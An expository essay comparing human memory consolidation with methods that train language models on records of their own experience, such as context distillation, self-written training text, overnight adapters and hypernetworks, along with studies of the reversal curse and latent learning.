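Few experiments have tested whether recall helps people learn a general rule, because most have repeated single events. A better experiment would have people visit a chain of imaginary shops that follows a rule, such as every branch with a green door closing on Mondays. Some people would make six different visits, and others would repeat one visit six times. Half of each group would practise recalling their visits, and the other half would read descriptions of them. A week later, everyone would say when a branch they had never seen is likely to be closed. If recall helps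 to extract the rule, it should improve these answers most among people who made six different visits, even when they remember the individual visits no better than those who read descriptions. If the advantage disappears once memory for the visits is equal, recall has only preserved the events people use to work out the answer.

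## Training a language model on records of its own experience

If the software agent's owners fine-tuned it directly on its six logs, it would learn to predict logs, including the long searches that found nothing. They would rather have a model that starts each session with an empty context window but acts as if it had just read the logs. Context distillation trains a model to do this by changing its weights so that the answers it gives without a record in its context window more closely match those it gives with the record.

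### Teacher and student with the same weights

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, described the method in general terms. Ordinary distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. In context distillation the two start as the same model and differ only in what they can read. The teacher receives the record, *C*, and a task, *x*, while the student receives only the task. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

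*L*(θ) = average over tasks *x* of KL[*P*(answer | *C*, *x*) ‖ *P*θ(answer | *x*)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL[*P* ‖ *Q*] = Σ *P*(*y*) · ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

The divergence is zero when the teacher and the student give every possible answer *y* the same probability. Suppose the agent has to run the website's tests and can start either by launching the database or by reading error messages. The teacher, which is given the logs, launches the database first 90 per cent of the time, and the student, which is not, does so 20 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. If training raises the student's probability from 20 to 80 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.04. In practice, engineers compare the two models at every word fragment of an answer.

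In one experiment, Snell and colleagues tested distillation on ten tasks that came with written instructions. With a task description and four examples in its context window, the model scored 43.4 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the reference answers. Without them it scored 9.0, because the rest of the input didn't show which task to do. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without the description or examples.

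Snell and colleagues assumed that the developer would supply suitable tasks, but later systems generate the tasks from the record. *RoDeL* (2026) describes this process as two steps, synthesis and distillation. A model writes questions about the record, the teacher answers them with access to the record, and the student trains on those answers without seeing the record.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a drawback of training on the teacher's answers. A student without the capacity to match the teacher exactly may spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, and write none of it well. To avoid this, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, with *P* and *Q* swapped in the formula, which penalizes the student for answers the teacher would not give. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this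 method to a model's own experience. The model attempts some problems, writes down lessons from each attempt without being told whether its solution was right, and collects the lessons in its context window. Training then builds the effect of these lessons into the weights.

The comparison with the brain is strongest for this procedure. On the transfer view, the neocortex comes to produce alone what it could at first produce only with the hippocampus. In context distillation, a network similarly learns to respond without a record as it first did only with one. The tests are also similar, since an engineer removes the record and measures what is left, much as Kim and Fanselow did when they damaged the hippocampus of rats that had learned a fear. But the training loss measures only the network's answers, so it can't distinguish a fact from a habit. Snell and colleagues compared their method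 to typing a friend's phone number until one can do it without thinking, which is learning a skill.

### A model that writes its own study notes

Records rarely come in a form that suits training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using short factual passages and questions about them. A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 per cent of the questions without seeing the passage. Fine-tuning it on the passage raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Fine-tuning it on both the passage and its own statements of what the passage implied raised the score to 39.7 per cent.

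SEAL teaches a language model to write more useful statements to train on, called self-edits. The model reads a passage and writes five candidate self-edits. The system trains a LoRA adapter on each candidate, using a separate copy of the model each time, and each copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The system keeps the candidate whose copy did best and fine-tunes the model to write more text like it. After two rounds of 50 passages, accuracy on new passages was 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent reached with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model was trained on 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8 per cent with its own self-edits and 39.4 per cent with GPT-4.1's statements.

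A self-edit can also specify how to train. On a set of visual puzzles, a smaller model chose how to rotate or flip the examples and which learning rate to use. After reinforcement learning, its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), up from 20 per cent before. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with good settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program by which a system modifies itself, whereas SEAL allows only training data and settings.

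SEAL takes a lot of compute because testing each candidate self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five candidates each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

Zweiger and colleagues compare their model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam, and they don't claim to imitate consolidation. Even so, SEAL implements one idea from the selective view, that a system should store what will help it later. Sun and colleagues had to ask how a brain could judge what will help before those later situations happen. This problem doesn't arise during SEAL's reinforcement learning, because somebody has already written questions for each practice passage. After that training, the model can write self-edits for passages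 without questions.

### A night's training on a day's conversations

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a programmer who works with the same assistant every day. During the day, the assistant keeps new information in its context window. Overnight, the system turns the transcripts into an adapter in three stages.

In the reflection stage, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the transcripts three times and lists facts worth keeping. These are lessons from errors, the user's preferences about how to work, and details of the project, such as a limit of 100 requests a minute from any one address. In the synthesis stage, Claude writes 20 short dialogues for each fact, each with a question the user might ask and a good reply. The wording varies because models trained on one phrasing of a fact often fail to produce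 it when a question uses another. In the training stage, a LoRA adapter for a model with 7 billion weights trains on the full set of dialogues eight times.

The experiment used ten software conversations, each about as long as a short novel, and 1,146 questions about them. Claude then wrote three further conversations to continue each project. Some coding assistants replace old text with a summary when their context window fills up. Dennis and colleagues simulated this by cutting the text to a sixth of its length before each continuation. For the trained model, they extracted about 920 facts per project from all four conversations and trained on roughly 18,000 dialogues. The table gives the percentage of questions about the original conversation that each version answered correctly.

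| What the model had | Preferences | Lessons from errors | Project details | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Summary after three cycles | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained adapter, no text | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Most of the loss from summarising came in the first cycle, which left 43.2 per cent. The trained model stayed between 80 and 82 per cent throughout. Training took 1.5 hours on a data-centre chip or 8.2 hours on a gaming card, and the whole process cost about five dollars a night.

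This is strong evidence that a small adapter can hold many details of one person's work, but weaker evidence about memory that builds up over months. Every cycle discards the old adapter and trains a new one on the facts from every conversation so far, so we can't tell from the flat curve whether a new night's training would damage what the model learned on earlier nights. The 90.1 per cent also comes from a model that had only the original conversation in its context window, without the three continuations.

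The test is close to the training in several ways. The questions have the same two-message format as the practice dialogues. Claude wrote the conversations, the practice material and the questions, and judged the answers. Dennis and colleagues chose eight passes after checking the adapters on the test questions. The choice probably mattered little, since accuracy barely changed after that. A standard early-stopping rule would have ended training at the third pass, when the average loss on the test questions was lowest. That average later doubled because of a few badly predicted word fragments, while the answers improved.

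A high score also doesn't guarantee that the lessons are true. One sample lesson, also given as an example of a test fact, is that Python has no function called hmac.new(), but it does. The judge compares each answer with the fact that Claude extracted, so it would mark an answer that repeats this mistake as correct.

Dennis and colleagues call the project details "episodic", but a request limit is a fact about a project, not a memory of an event. They did not ask the model what happened in a particular session, or in what order. Their system implements two parts of the theory of complementary learning systems, a store of single sessions and practice that mixes old material with new, but it mostly lacks the slow learner. In the theory, the neocortex keeps what it learned yesterday and fits today's learning into it, whereas their system rebuilds its adapter every night and relearns the earlier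 material from its stored sessions.

### Google's sleep framework

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) changed the network as well as its training data. A Google Research post from October 2026, *The sleep framework*, presents the method as a way for language models to keep learning new facts after release.

Behrouz and colleagues replace fixed weights with a chain of blocks that keep learning, each at its own rate. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the faster one changes ten times before the slower one changes once. Anything the slower block hasn't learned by then may be lost.

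Their system therefore starts a sleep phase just before the faster block updates. It calculates the block's new weights without yet using them, and gives the slower block a new low-rank expert, a small set of extra weights much like a LoRA adapter. The current network acts as the teacher, and the student is the same network with the faster block's new weights and the new expert in place. Training changes only the expert, until the student's output resembles the teacher's, so the expert learns to supply what the update would otherwise have removed. The student also practises continuing texts that the teacher wrote, and the system rewards it for matching their meaning and for using similar wording. Afterwards the faster block takes on its new weights and removes any experts it gained in earlier sleeps.

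The next phase, "dreaming", builds on SEAL and changes the weights, unlike offline methods that only rewrite a model's notes. The model writes candidate training texts with a passage in its context window. Each block also uses one randomly chosen expert, so that unrelated knowledge can mix with the passage. Fine-tuning on every candidate would be slow, so the system scores them by their gradients, which indicate how much each would change the weights. It keeps the top candidates and a few random ones, trains a copy of the model on each, and rewards the candidates that improve the model's answers.

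Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test with passages and questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the passage.

| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without selection by gradient | 47.1 | 45.2 |
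| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain in this test comes from dreaming. Without it, the system scores only about four points higher than an untrained model, so for isolated facts, writing good practice text matters much more than the elaborate transfer between blocks. On the visual puzzles, sleep succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and SEAL in 72.5 per cent. If sleep was given 40 attempts, as SEAL was, the difference is three successes.

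The evidence for the transfer between blocks comes from other tests. An 8-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent with this phase alone. It still reached 78.2 without the new experts and 76.8 without the reward for imitating the teacher. In the most relevant test, a model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages absent from its earlier training. A model that relied on its context window lost most of its gains when it learned both in succession, while a version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Two lessons are still very few, but Dennis and colleagues' experiment did not test how learning one lesson affects another.

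Behrouz and colleagues liken the transfer between blocks to slow-wave sleep and the second phase to REM sleep, the stage people most associate with dreams. The framework does contain parts that learn at different speeds, and it trains on text it generates itself to protect what it knows, as Robins proposed in 1995. But it does not store single events. The faster block holds a blend of recent material, so the system could not replay one particular session from it. Other biological terms fit more loosely. "Synaptic pruning", for example, means emptying the faster block's experts once their content has been transferred. The dreaming phase is also less closed off from the world than sleep, because the passage stays in the context window and questions about it determine which dreams earn a reward.

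### Measuring what the weights take in

With such different tests, it is hard to compare one system with another. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, proposed two measures that would suit all of them:

consolidation rate = (score after training − score before) / (score with the record in view − score before)

retention rate = score after training / score before, on everything that should not change

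On the first measure, Dennis and colleagues' adapter recovered 87 per cent of the benefit of having the text, compared with 32 per cent for repeated summarising. They did not test the adapter's effect on general abilities or on safety, so they have no retention rate.

Zhang and colleagues also assembled five groups of tests, in which a model has to learn from an agent's past attempts, use Python packages released too recently for it to know, adopt a persona, refuse questions about certain people, or accept changed facts. The changed facts arrive one after another, and the system is not allowed to keep the earlier records, a stricter rule than in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

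Their own method, also called Cortex, is context distillation on questions that the model writes by guessing where a record might help later. The training matches both the probabilities of each word and the activity inside every layer of the network. It changes only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. One version, Synaptic, adjusts the existing connections with low-rank changes like LoRA's, and another, Structural, adds new units.

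After 50 facts had been changed one at a time, the Structural version of a 14-billion-parameter model had a consolidation rate of 88.9 per cent and a retention rate of 99.8 per cent. The Synaptic version's rates were 80.6 and 97.2 per cent. The best earlier editing method in the comparison had a consolidation rate of 28.5 per cent.

An ablation in this experiment provides some of the best evidence that replay matters in language models. Cortex keeps its old practice questions, has the model answer them again before each update, and adds them to the new training data. Zhang and colleagues removed these questions but kept all the weights from earlier updates frozen. They then tested each of the first 25 facts after 25 further updates. With replay, both versions still answered more than 96 per cent of the questions correctly. Without it, the Structural version answered 40.5 per cent correctly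 and the Synaptic version 8.0 per cent. Freezing the weights was not enough to preserve the facts, because later updates changed the signals that reached those weights. McClelland and colleagues' argument for interleaving therefore holds even when new learning can't overwrite the old weights.

Some tests with agents come close to the software agent's situation. Zhang and colleagues collected attempts at 140 text-based household games, summarised what had worked and what had failed, and trained models on the summary's effects together with successful games. On 134 new games, one model gained about 30 per cent more from the training than from reading the summary, but its retention rate was only about 88 per cent. In simulated customer service, reading the summary raised another model's success rate only from 60.3 to 64.7 per cent. The Structural version reached 62.0 per cent, and the Synaptic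 version fell below the starting rate, to 56.3 per cent.

The names of the two versions refer to stronger synapses and new ones, but Zhang and colleagues say they don't mean the mechanisms are equivalent. Cortex implements and tests one part of the biological account, interleaving. It has no lasting store of events. Zhang and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues on selective consolidation, but Cortex predicts which questions will come up rather than measuring which relations are predictable.

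The "hippocampus" in a network design may regulate learning rather than supply examples for replay. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), it stores something about each task and then controls how the rest of the network changes during later learning, but it never replays the stored content.

### An adapter in ten seconds

All the methods so far use gradient descent whenever a new record arrives. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, did that work in advance. Their system, CLAM, includes a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. It reads the language model's internal activity during each past session and folds it into a summary of fixed size, *Q*. Apart from a rescaling step, the update after session *t* is

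*Q*ₜ = (1 − *g*) · *Q*ₜ₋₁ + *g* · *x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ comes from the new session and the gate, *g*, is between 0 and 1. This is the running average from the example of birds that fly, except that the hypernetwork has learned when to make the step large. After the last session it turns *Q* into a LoRA adapter. CLAM also keeps the sessions as text, and adds the five most relevant pieces to the context window whenever someone asks a question.

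The hypernetwork learned by context distillation. A teacher model answered questions with a full history in its context, and the hypernetwork had to produce adapters that let a model give the same answers without that history. Suri and Manocha generated about 900,000 training examples from the conversations of nearly 24,000 invented people.

The researchers tested three models on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The models answered 22 to 24 per cent correctly with the adapter alone, 41 to 48 per cent with only the retrieved text, and 48 to 55 per cent with both. The adapter helped most, by 12 to 15 percentage points, when the search had missed the relevant passage. It still added about five points on two of the models when the researchers put the right passage in the context window.

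| | Cortex | CLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the weights | A new set of weights for each update | One adapter of fixed size for all sessions |
| Number of stored weights | 0.74 or 2.73 million per changed fact, in a model with 14 billion | 2.4 to 4.7 million in total, in models with 2 to 7 billion |
| Kept outside the weights | Old practice questions, for training only | Every session as text, for use in answers |
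| Work for a new record | Write questions and answers, then train by gradient descent | Run the hypernetwork, about 10 seconds for a whole conversation |
| Work beforehand | A small bank of general questions | Training a hypernetwork for each base model |

After 50 facts, the Structural version of Cortex has added 37 million weights. This is less than 0.3 per cent of the model, but the total keeps growing. CLAM's adapter stays the same size, and its low score without the text suggests that it has to leave out a lot. The two sets of scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

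CLAM goes further than the others in giving single events and general knowledge separate stores that both contribute to an answer. It resembles the transformation view in that the details stay in the text however old they are. In what Suri and Manocha call consolidation, the system reads each session once, so there is no replay or slow learning. The slow learning happened earlier, on the lives of fictional people. It is uncertain how much the adapter accumulates. When the researchers erased *Q* before every session, so that the adapter reflected only the last one, accuracy fell by about five points on two models but did not fall on the third.

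### Where the general rule comes from

McClelland and colleagues' network learned its internal patterns for robins and canaries during training, and the patterns became similar because the two birds required similar answers. The museum-goer's rule could have formed in the same way, from what her six visits had in common. In most systems that train on an agent's experience, however, a language model puts the rule into words before any weights change.

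In Dennis and colleagues' work, Claude does this by listing facts, and in Cortex the summaries of household games do it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*, had a model compare a successful attempt with a failed one and write down where the failure began. They also distilled many successful attempts into a set of learned numbers that the model reads at the start of its input, which leaves its weights unchanged. Their agent succeeded on 65.1 per cent of database tasks, compared with 58.4 per cent for the best competing method, and on 50.1 per cent of operating-system tasks, compared with 48.4 per cent. They cite Spens and Burgess as an inspiration, but their system has no counterpart to a neocortex that learns.

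This is convenient for the company with the six logs. A capable model could read two of them, see that the database was down both times, and write "start the database first". Training would then only have to store that sentence and make the agent act on it. A person can also work out a rule by thinking over a few occasions. But if the rule is already in the training text, the experiment can't show that repeated training on single events produces general knowledge, which is how the neocortex acquires it according to the transfer view.

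CLAM comes closer to testing this, because its hypernetwork takes whole sessions as input and nobody writes out the lessons. On 27 questions that required information from several sessions, the three models answered one, three and three correctly with retrieved text alone, and seven, seven and nine with the adapter added. The adapter seems to have supplied information that no single passage contained, though 27 questions is a small sample. On questions about facts that had changed over time, adding the adapter made two of the three models less accurate.

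## Whether trained-in memories can be used as knowledge

Suppose training has taught the software agent to start the database whenever the website's tests fail. A colleague then asks what will stop working if she shuts the database down for an afternoon. An engineer who had learned the same lesson could tell her that the tests will fail, even if nobody had ever told him so directly. Researchers have mostly tested systems that train on experience by asking them questions close to the training text, so a good score doesn't show that the agent could answer her.

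### Stored but out of reach

A network can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which city a named woman was born in, and asked the same questions about the other half.

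The models could continue the biographies almost perfectly, but they could answer few questions about people not covered in their question-answering practice. Repeating the biographies more often didn't help, though more varied training data did. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times still failed.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
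| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from a model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had learned from a single text, the classifiers could rarely identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned something like "the person who was born on this date and went to this university works here". A question supplies only the person's name, so the model lacked the other details it needed to recall the employer. After training on five varied texts, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as the person's name had appeared.

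The order of the sentences was incidental to one text, much as the rain was incidental to one visit to the museum. A network trained on only one text about a person can't distinguish facts about the person from features of the text. But it can partly learn the difference from biographies of other people. When some people had several biographies, the model also answered more questions correctly about those who had only one.

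Training on the questions from the start also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people with the biographies, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying from past exam papers, because the model learned the answers in the form it would need.

### Facts that work in one direction

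Varying the wording is not always enough. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further group of celebrities appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

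When the description had come first in training, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1 per cent of names. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for 50 per cent of names, but the right name for none of the descriptions. It didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the context window. Berglund and colleagues called the failure to reverse trained statements the reversal curse. They also saw signs of it in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

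Bayes' rule shows how much the network was missing. Suppose a model has learned 30 names, all equally likely, and gives a description a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. The probability of the right name, given the description, should then be

0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.001) = 0.97

But nothing in training makes a network's probabilities agree in this way. Gradient descent on "A is B" changes the weights so that B becomes more likely after A. Berglund and colleagues call this update "myopic" because it doesn't depend on whether the network will later need to predict A from B.

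Engineers can remove the reversal failure by training models on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical once a model had seen both orders, and concludes that the failure is caused by word order rather than by an inability to understand inverse relations.

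But a model that answers in both directions may simply have stored the fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained models to fill in hidden words. Sometimes the name was hidden, so the models had to produce it from the description. On the invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from almost nothing to 45 per cent in one model and 86 per cent in another. When the names were never hidden, reverse accuracy fell to zero. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In one model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The classifier could detect only linear connections, so a more complicated one might still exist.

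Newer models seem to do much better on familiar facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without first writing out their reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-read, but it could recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones.

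GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, and reasoning cut this gap to two percentage points. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models link the two halves of a fact in both directions but fail to recall the reverse. However, a model that sees four names can check each one in the forward direction, so it can recognise the right name without a reverse link. GPT-5 had also probably read many of these facts in both orders. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues still found reverse accuracy near zero after ordinary training on new facts that always appeared in one order, as the lessons in an agent's logs might.

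### The same facts in the context window

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put the facts in its context window. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts, the model reversed nearly every fact in its context but almost none it had been fine-tuned on. Each question offered four names to choose from, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. Fine-tuning had made it more likely to choose the names it had been trained to produce.

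The fine-tuned model did better when the facts belonged to a larger structure. The researchers invented nonsense names for 110 categories of animals and objects and arranged them like real ones, so that the made-up equivalent of dogs was a kind of the made-up equivalent of mammals. The fine-tuned model then got some reversals right. Similarly, someone who has forgotten that eagles are birds might still guess it after learning that eagles have wings. McClelland's network used the same kind of similarity to infer what a sparrow can do. This method works only where the answer can be inferred from related facts.

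Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw inferences from the facts while they were in its prompt, then added these inferences to the training text. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked as well as putting the original facts in the prompt, or better. This helps explain why systems such as SEAL train on written implications of a passage. But a person or a model has to choose in advance which implications will matter.

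A second paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The title comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water in a maze without stopping. When they were later hungry, they ran straight to the food, which showed that they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

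Networks fail at this because they are trained on particular tasks. During training, a network is given some information, *x*, and a task, *t*, such as a question about *x*. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever way helps produce the right answer to *t*. The network may be able to answer a different question about *x*, *t*′, easily with *x* in view, but no training step has made the weights produce that answer without it. A system that can retrieve *x* itself can work out the answer when asked. The museum-goer never needed to know whether the entrance had a step, but if a friend in a wheelchair asks, she can picture the door and check.

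The researchers tested this with 4,096 invented codes, each of which replaced 40 letters with other symbols. For some codes, certain letters appeared in the printed key but never in the practice messages. After training, a model could recite the whole key from memory and could encode those letters when given the key, but it almost always failed to encode them without it. A model that received the relevant document in its context window succeeded. In a maze with 20 objects, retrieving past journeys also helped an agent find the five objects that had never been its goal, though it was still much worse at finding these than the ones it had practised.

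These results show what retrieval could do under favourable conditions. The experimenters gave the model the right document along with some irrelevant ones, so it never had to search. The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Without training documents that both stated a fact and used it, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 per cent on reversals and 6 per cent on codes.

*Latent learning*, which McClelland co-wrote, adds another job for the hippocampus to the theory he co-wrote in 1995: bringing back a whole event so that a person can use it for something new. This is a reason to keep the trace after consolidation, as the transformation view says the brain does. But the animal evidence is mixed. A 1968 study reported that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, and a 1982 study reported that they did.

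### Getting facts back out of the weights

A model may also be able to get this flexibility without a separate store of episodes, by writing a fact from its weights into the context window and reasoning about it there. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to recall and combine them in writing before it answered. On questions that required joining two facts, it did about as well as a model that had all the facts in its context window. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts, which the model had never practised reasoning about. By contrast, adding inferences to the training text helped only with the set of facts for which the researchers had written them.

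Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the names it had learned, describing one as an architect, another as a hoverboard racer and another as a novelist, until it reached a free-diver. This is a rough version of the Bayes calculation, carried out in words. It fails if the model never produces the right name or gets a description wrong, and it usually failed on a single attempt. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model still did far better when the facts were in its context.

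So the agent might answer its colleague correctly by asking itself what it knows about the database and remembering the tests. That would work with a few dozen lessons but be less reliable with thousands, because the model has to think of the right lesson before checking it.

### How much one adapter can hold

These failures don't seem to come from a lack of space. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series, estimates that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

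An adapter is much smaller, and Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, calculated how long an episode one adapter can hold word for word. They studied an adapter on a single late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At each point in a story, every token *n* in the vocabulary receives a score

*yₙ* = *bₙ* + *hₙ* · *x*

where *bₙ* comes from the original network and the second term from the adapter. To store the story, the adapter has to give the correct next token the highest of 128,256 scores at every position.

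On its own, the adapter could store about 0.8 tokens for each unit in the layer it adjusts. When combined with the original network's predictions, it could store three to five. A 600-token story would therefore need about 750 units without those predictions, but only 120 to 200 with them. The original network already predicts many of the words, and usually ranks the right one highly when it doesn't come first, so the adapter only has to correct the errors. The adapter made the largest changes where the network was most wrong. Spens and Burgess's model hippocampus saves storage in the same way.

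Prior knowledge also made recall more robust. The margin by which the right token won rose from about 0.0002 to 0.22 on the study's own scale, so randomness in word choice was less likely to cause errors in the story. Across 104 stories, predictability accounted for 60 per cent of the differences in this margin. Tse's rats likewise learned new flavours quickly in a familiar arena, but they had to use what they learned to find food, while the adapter only had to recite.

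Reciting a stored story does not show that the model can use it as knowledge. When the output strayed from the story, it became incoherent, and the study did not test whether the model could answer questions about the events. Stepanyants and colleagues compare the adapter to a memory trace in the hippocampus and the original weights to the neocortex. They suggest that permanently adding the adapter to the original weights would be a simple analogue of systems consolidation. But merging leaves the sum of the two unchanged, so every prediction stays the same, and the memory is stored in a different place without becoming more general. Merging might make related episodes easier to learn, but they leave that question open.

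### Counting exposures

People often learn a usable fact from one conversation, while published training systems use dozens of texts for each fact. The table compares some of the numbers in this field.

| Learner and material | Exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults, eight rare words | About 7 rounds | Learned them |
| H.M., the same words | 20 rounds | Learned none |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's larger model, one biography per person | 1,350 | Could recite, but not answer questions |
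| GPT-3, invented celebrities | 30 wordings | Could answer in the trained direction only |
| Dennis and colleagues' overnight adapter | 20 dialogues, each read 8 times | Answered 80% of questions |

The human and machine counts measure different things. A person who hears a fact once may think about it several times that day, and her hippocampus may reactivate it many more times overnight. Nobody knows how many of these repetitions the neocortex needs. A language model can also learn from one exposure if the text stays in its context window, where it can even reverse the fact. Training the weights should therefore be compared with the neocortex alone, and the nearest human case in the table is H.M. The estimate that he would have needed 335 rounds is closer to the machine figures, but it extrapolates from a patient who had learned nothing.

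The need for many exposures is thus what complementary learning systems theory would predict for a slow learner. A more important difference is the source of the variety. Six trips to a museum naturally differ in weather and company, but in Dennis and colleagues' system a larger model had to supply the variety, so the dialogues could cover only the uses that model generated.

### What kind of memory this is

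Tulving defined semantic memory in 1972 as memory that keeps no record of its source and allows inference. Facts trained into a model usually keep no record of their source either, but they allow an inference only when training covered it, related facts suggest it, or the model reasons its way to it.

A text that a model learns in a single wording is neither semantic nor episodic memory. It keeps incidental details, such as the order of the sentences, but not when or where the model encountered it, and it includes no sense of having been there. The closest human equivalent may be a poem learned by heart. Someone who knows the poem can often recite the line after a quoted one, but has to start from an earlier verse to find the line before it.

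Berglund and colleagues note that people also recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and that experiments consistently find backward recall harder than forward recall. But they know of no human effect as extreme as the reversal curse, and a sequence of letters is not much like a fact about a person. Calderon and colleagues compare their models' failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person is sure she knows the word and recalls it after some effort. This similarity in behaviour is only weak evidence that the causes are alike.

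If people reverse facts by retrieving episodes, amnesia should make reversals especially hard. Someone who hears that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can later recall the sentence and use it to answer either "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" or "Who was the first woman in space?" Jon, who learns facts slowly without remembering the lessons, might answer the first question, which follows the order of the sentence, but fail the second, which reverses it. Experimenters could test this by teaching patients and healthy people new facts in one order until both groups answered direct questions equally well, then asking the reverse questions. If the patients did no worse on those, the neocortex must do something that current training methods don't.

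Training can preserve the source of a fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) also reports that models store more knowledge when each training text begins with the name of the website it came from, because they learn which sites are rich in facts. An engineer could likewise include a date and session number in every lesson, and the agent might then be able to state them. It would know these details the way K.C. knew facts about his life before the accident, without being able to relive the occasion. Without such a label, the agent can't tell whether a lesson came from six failed tests or one mistaken summary. The false claim about hmac.new() in Dennis and colleagues' data would look the same to it as a true one.

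## Whether experience belongs in the weights or in written notes

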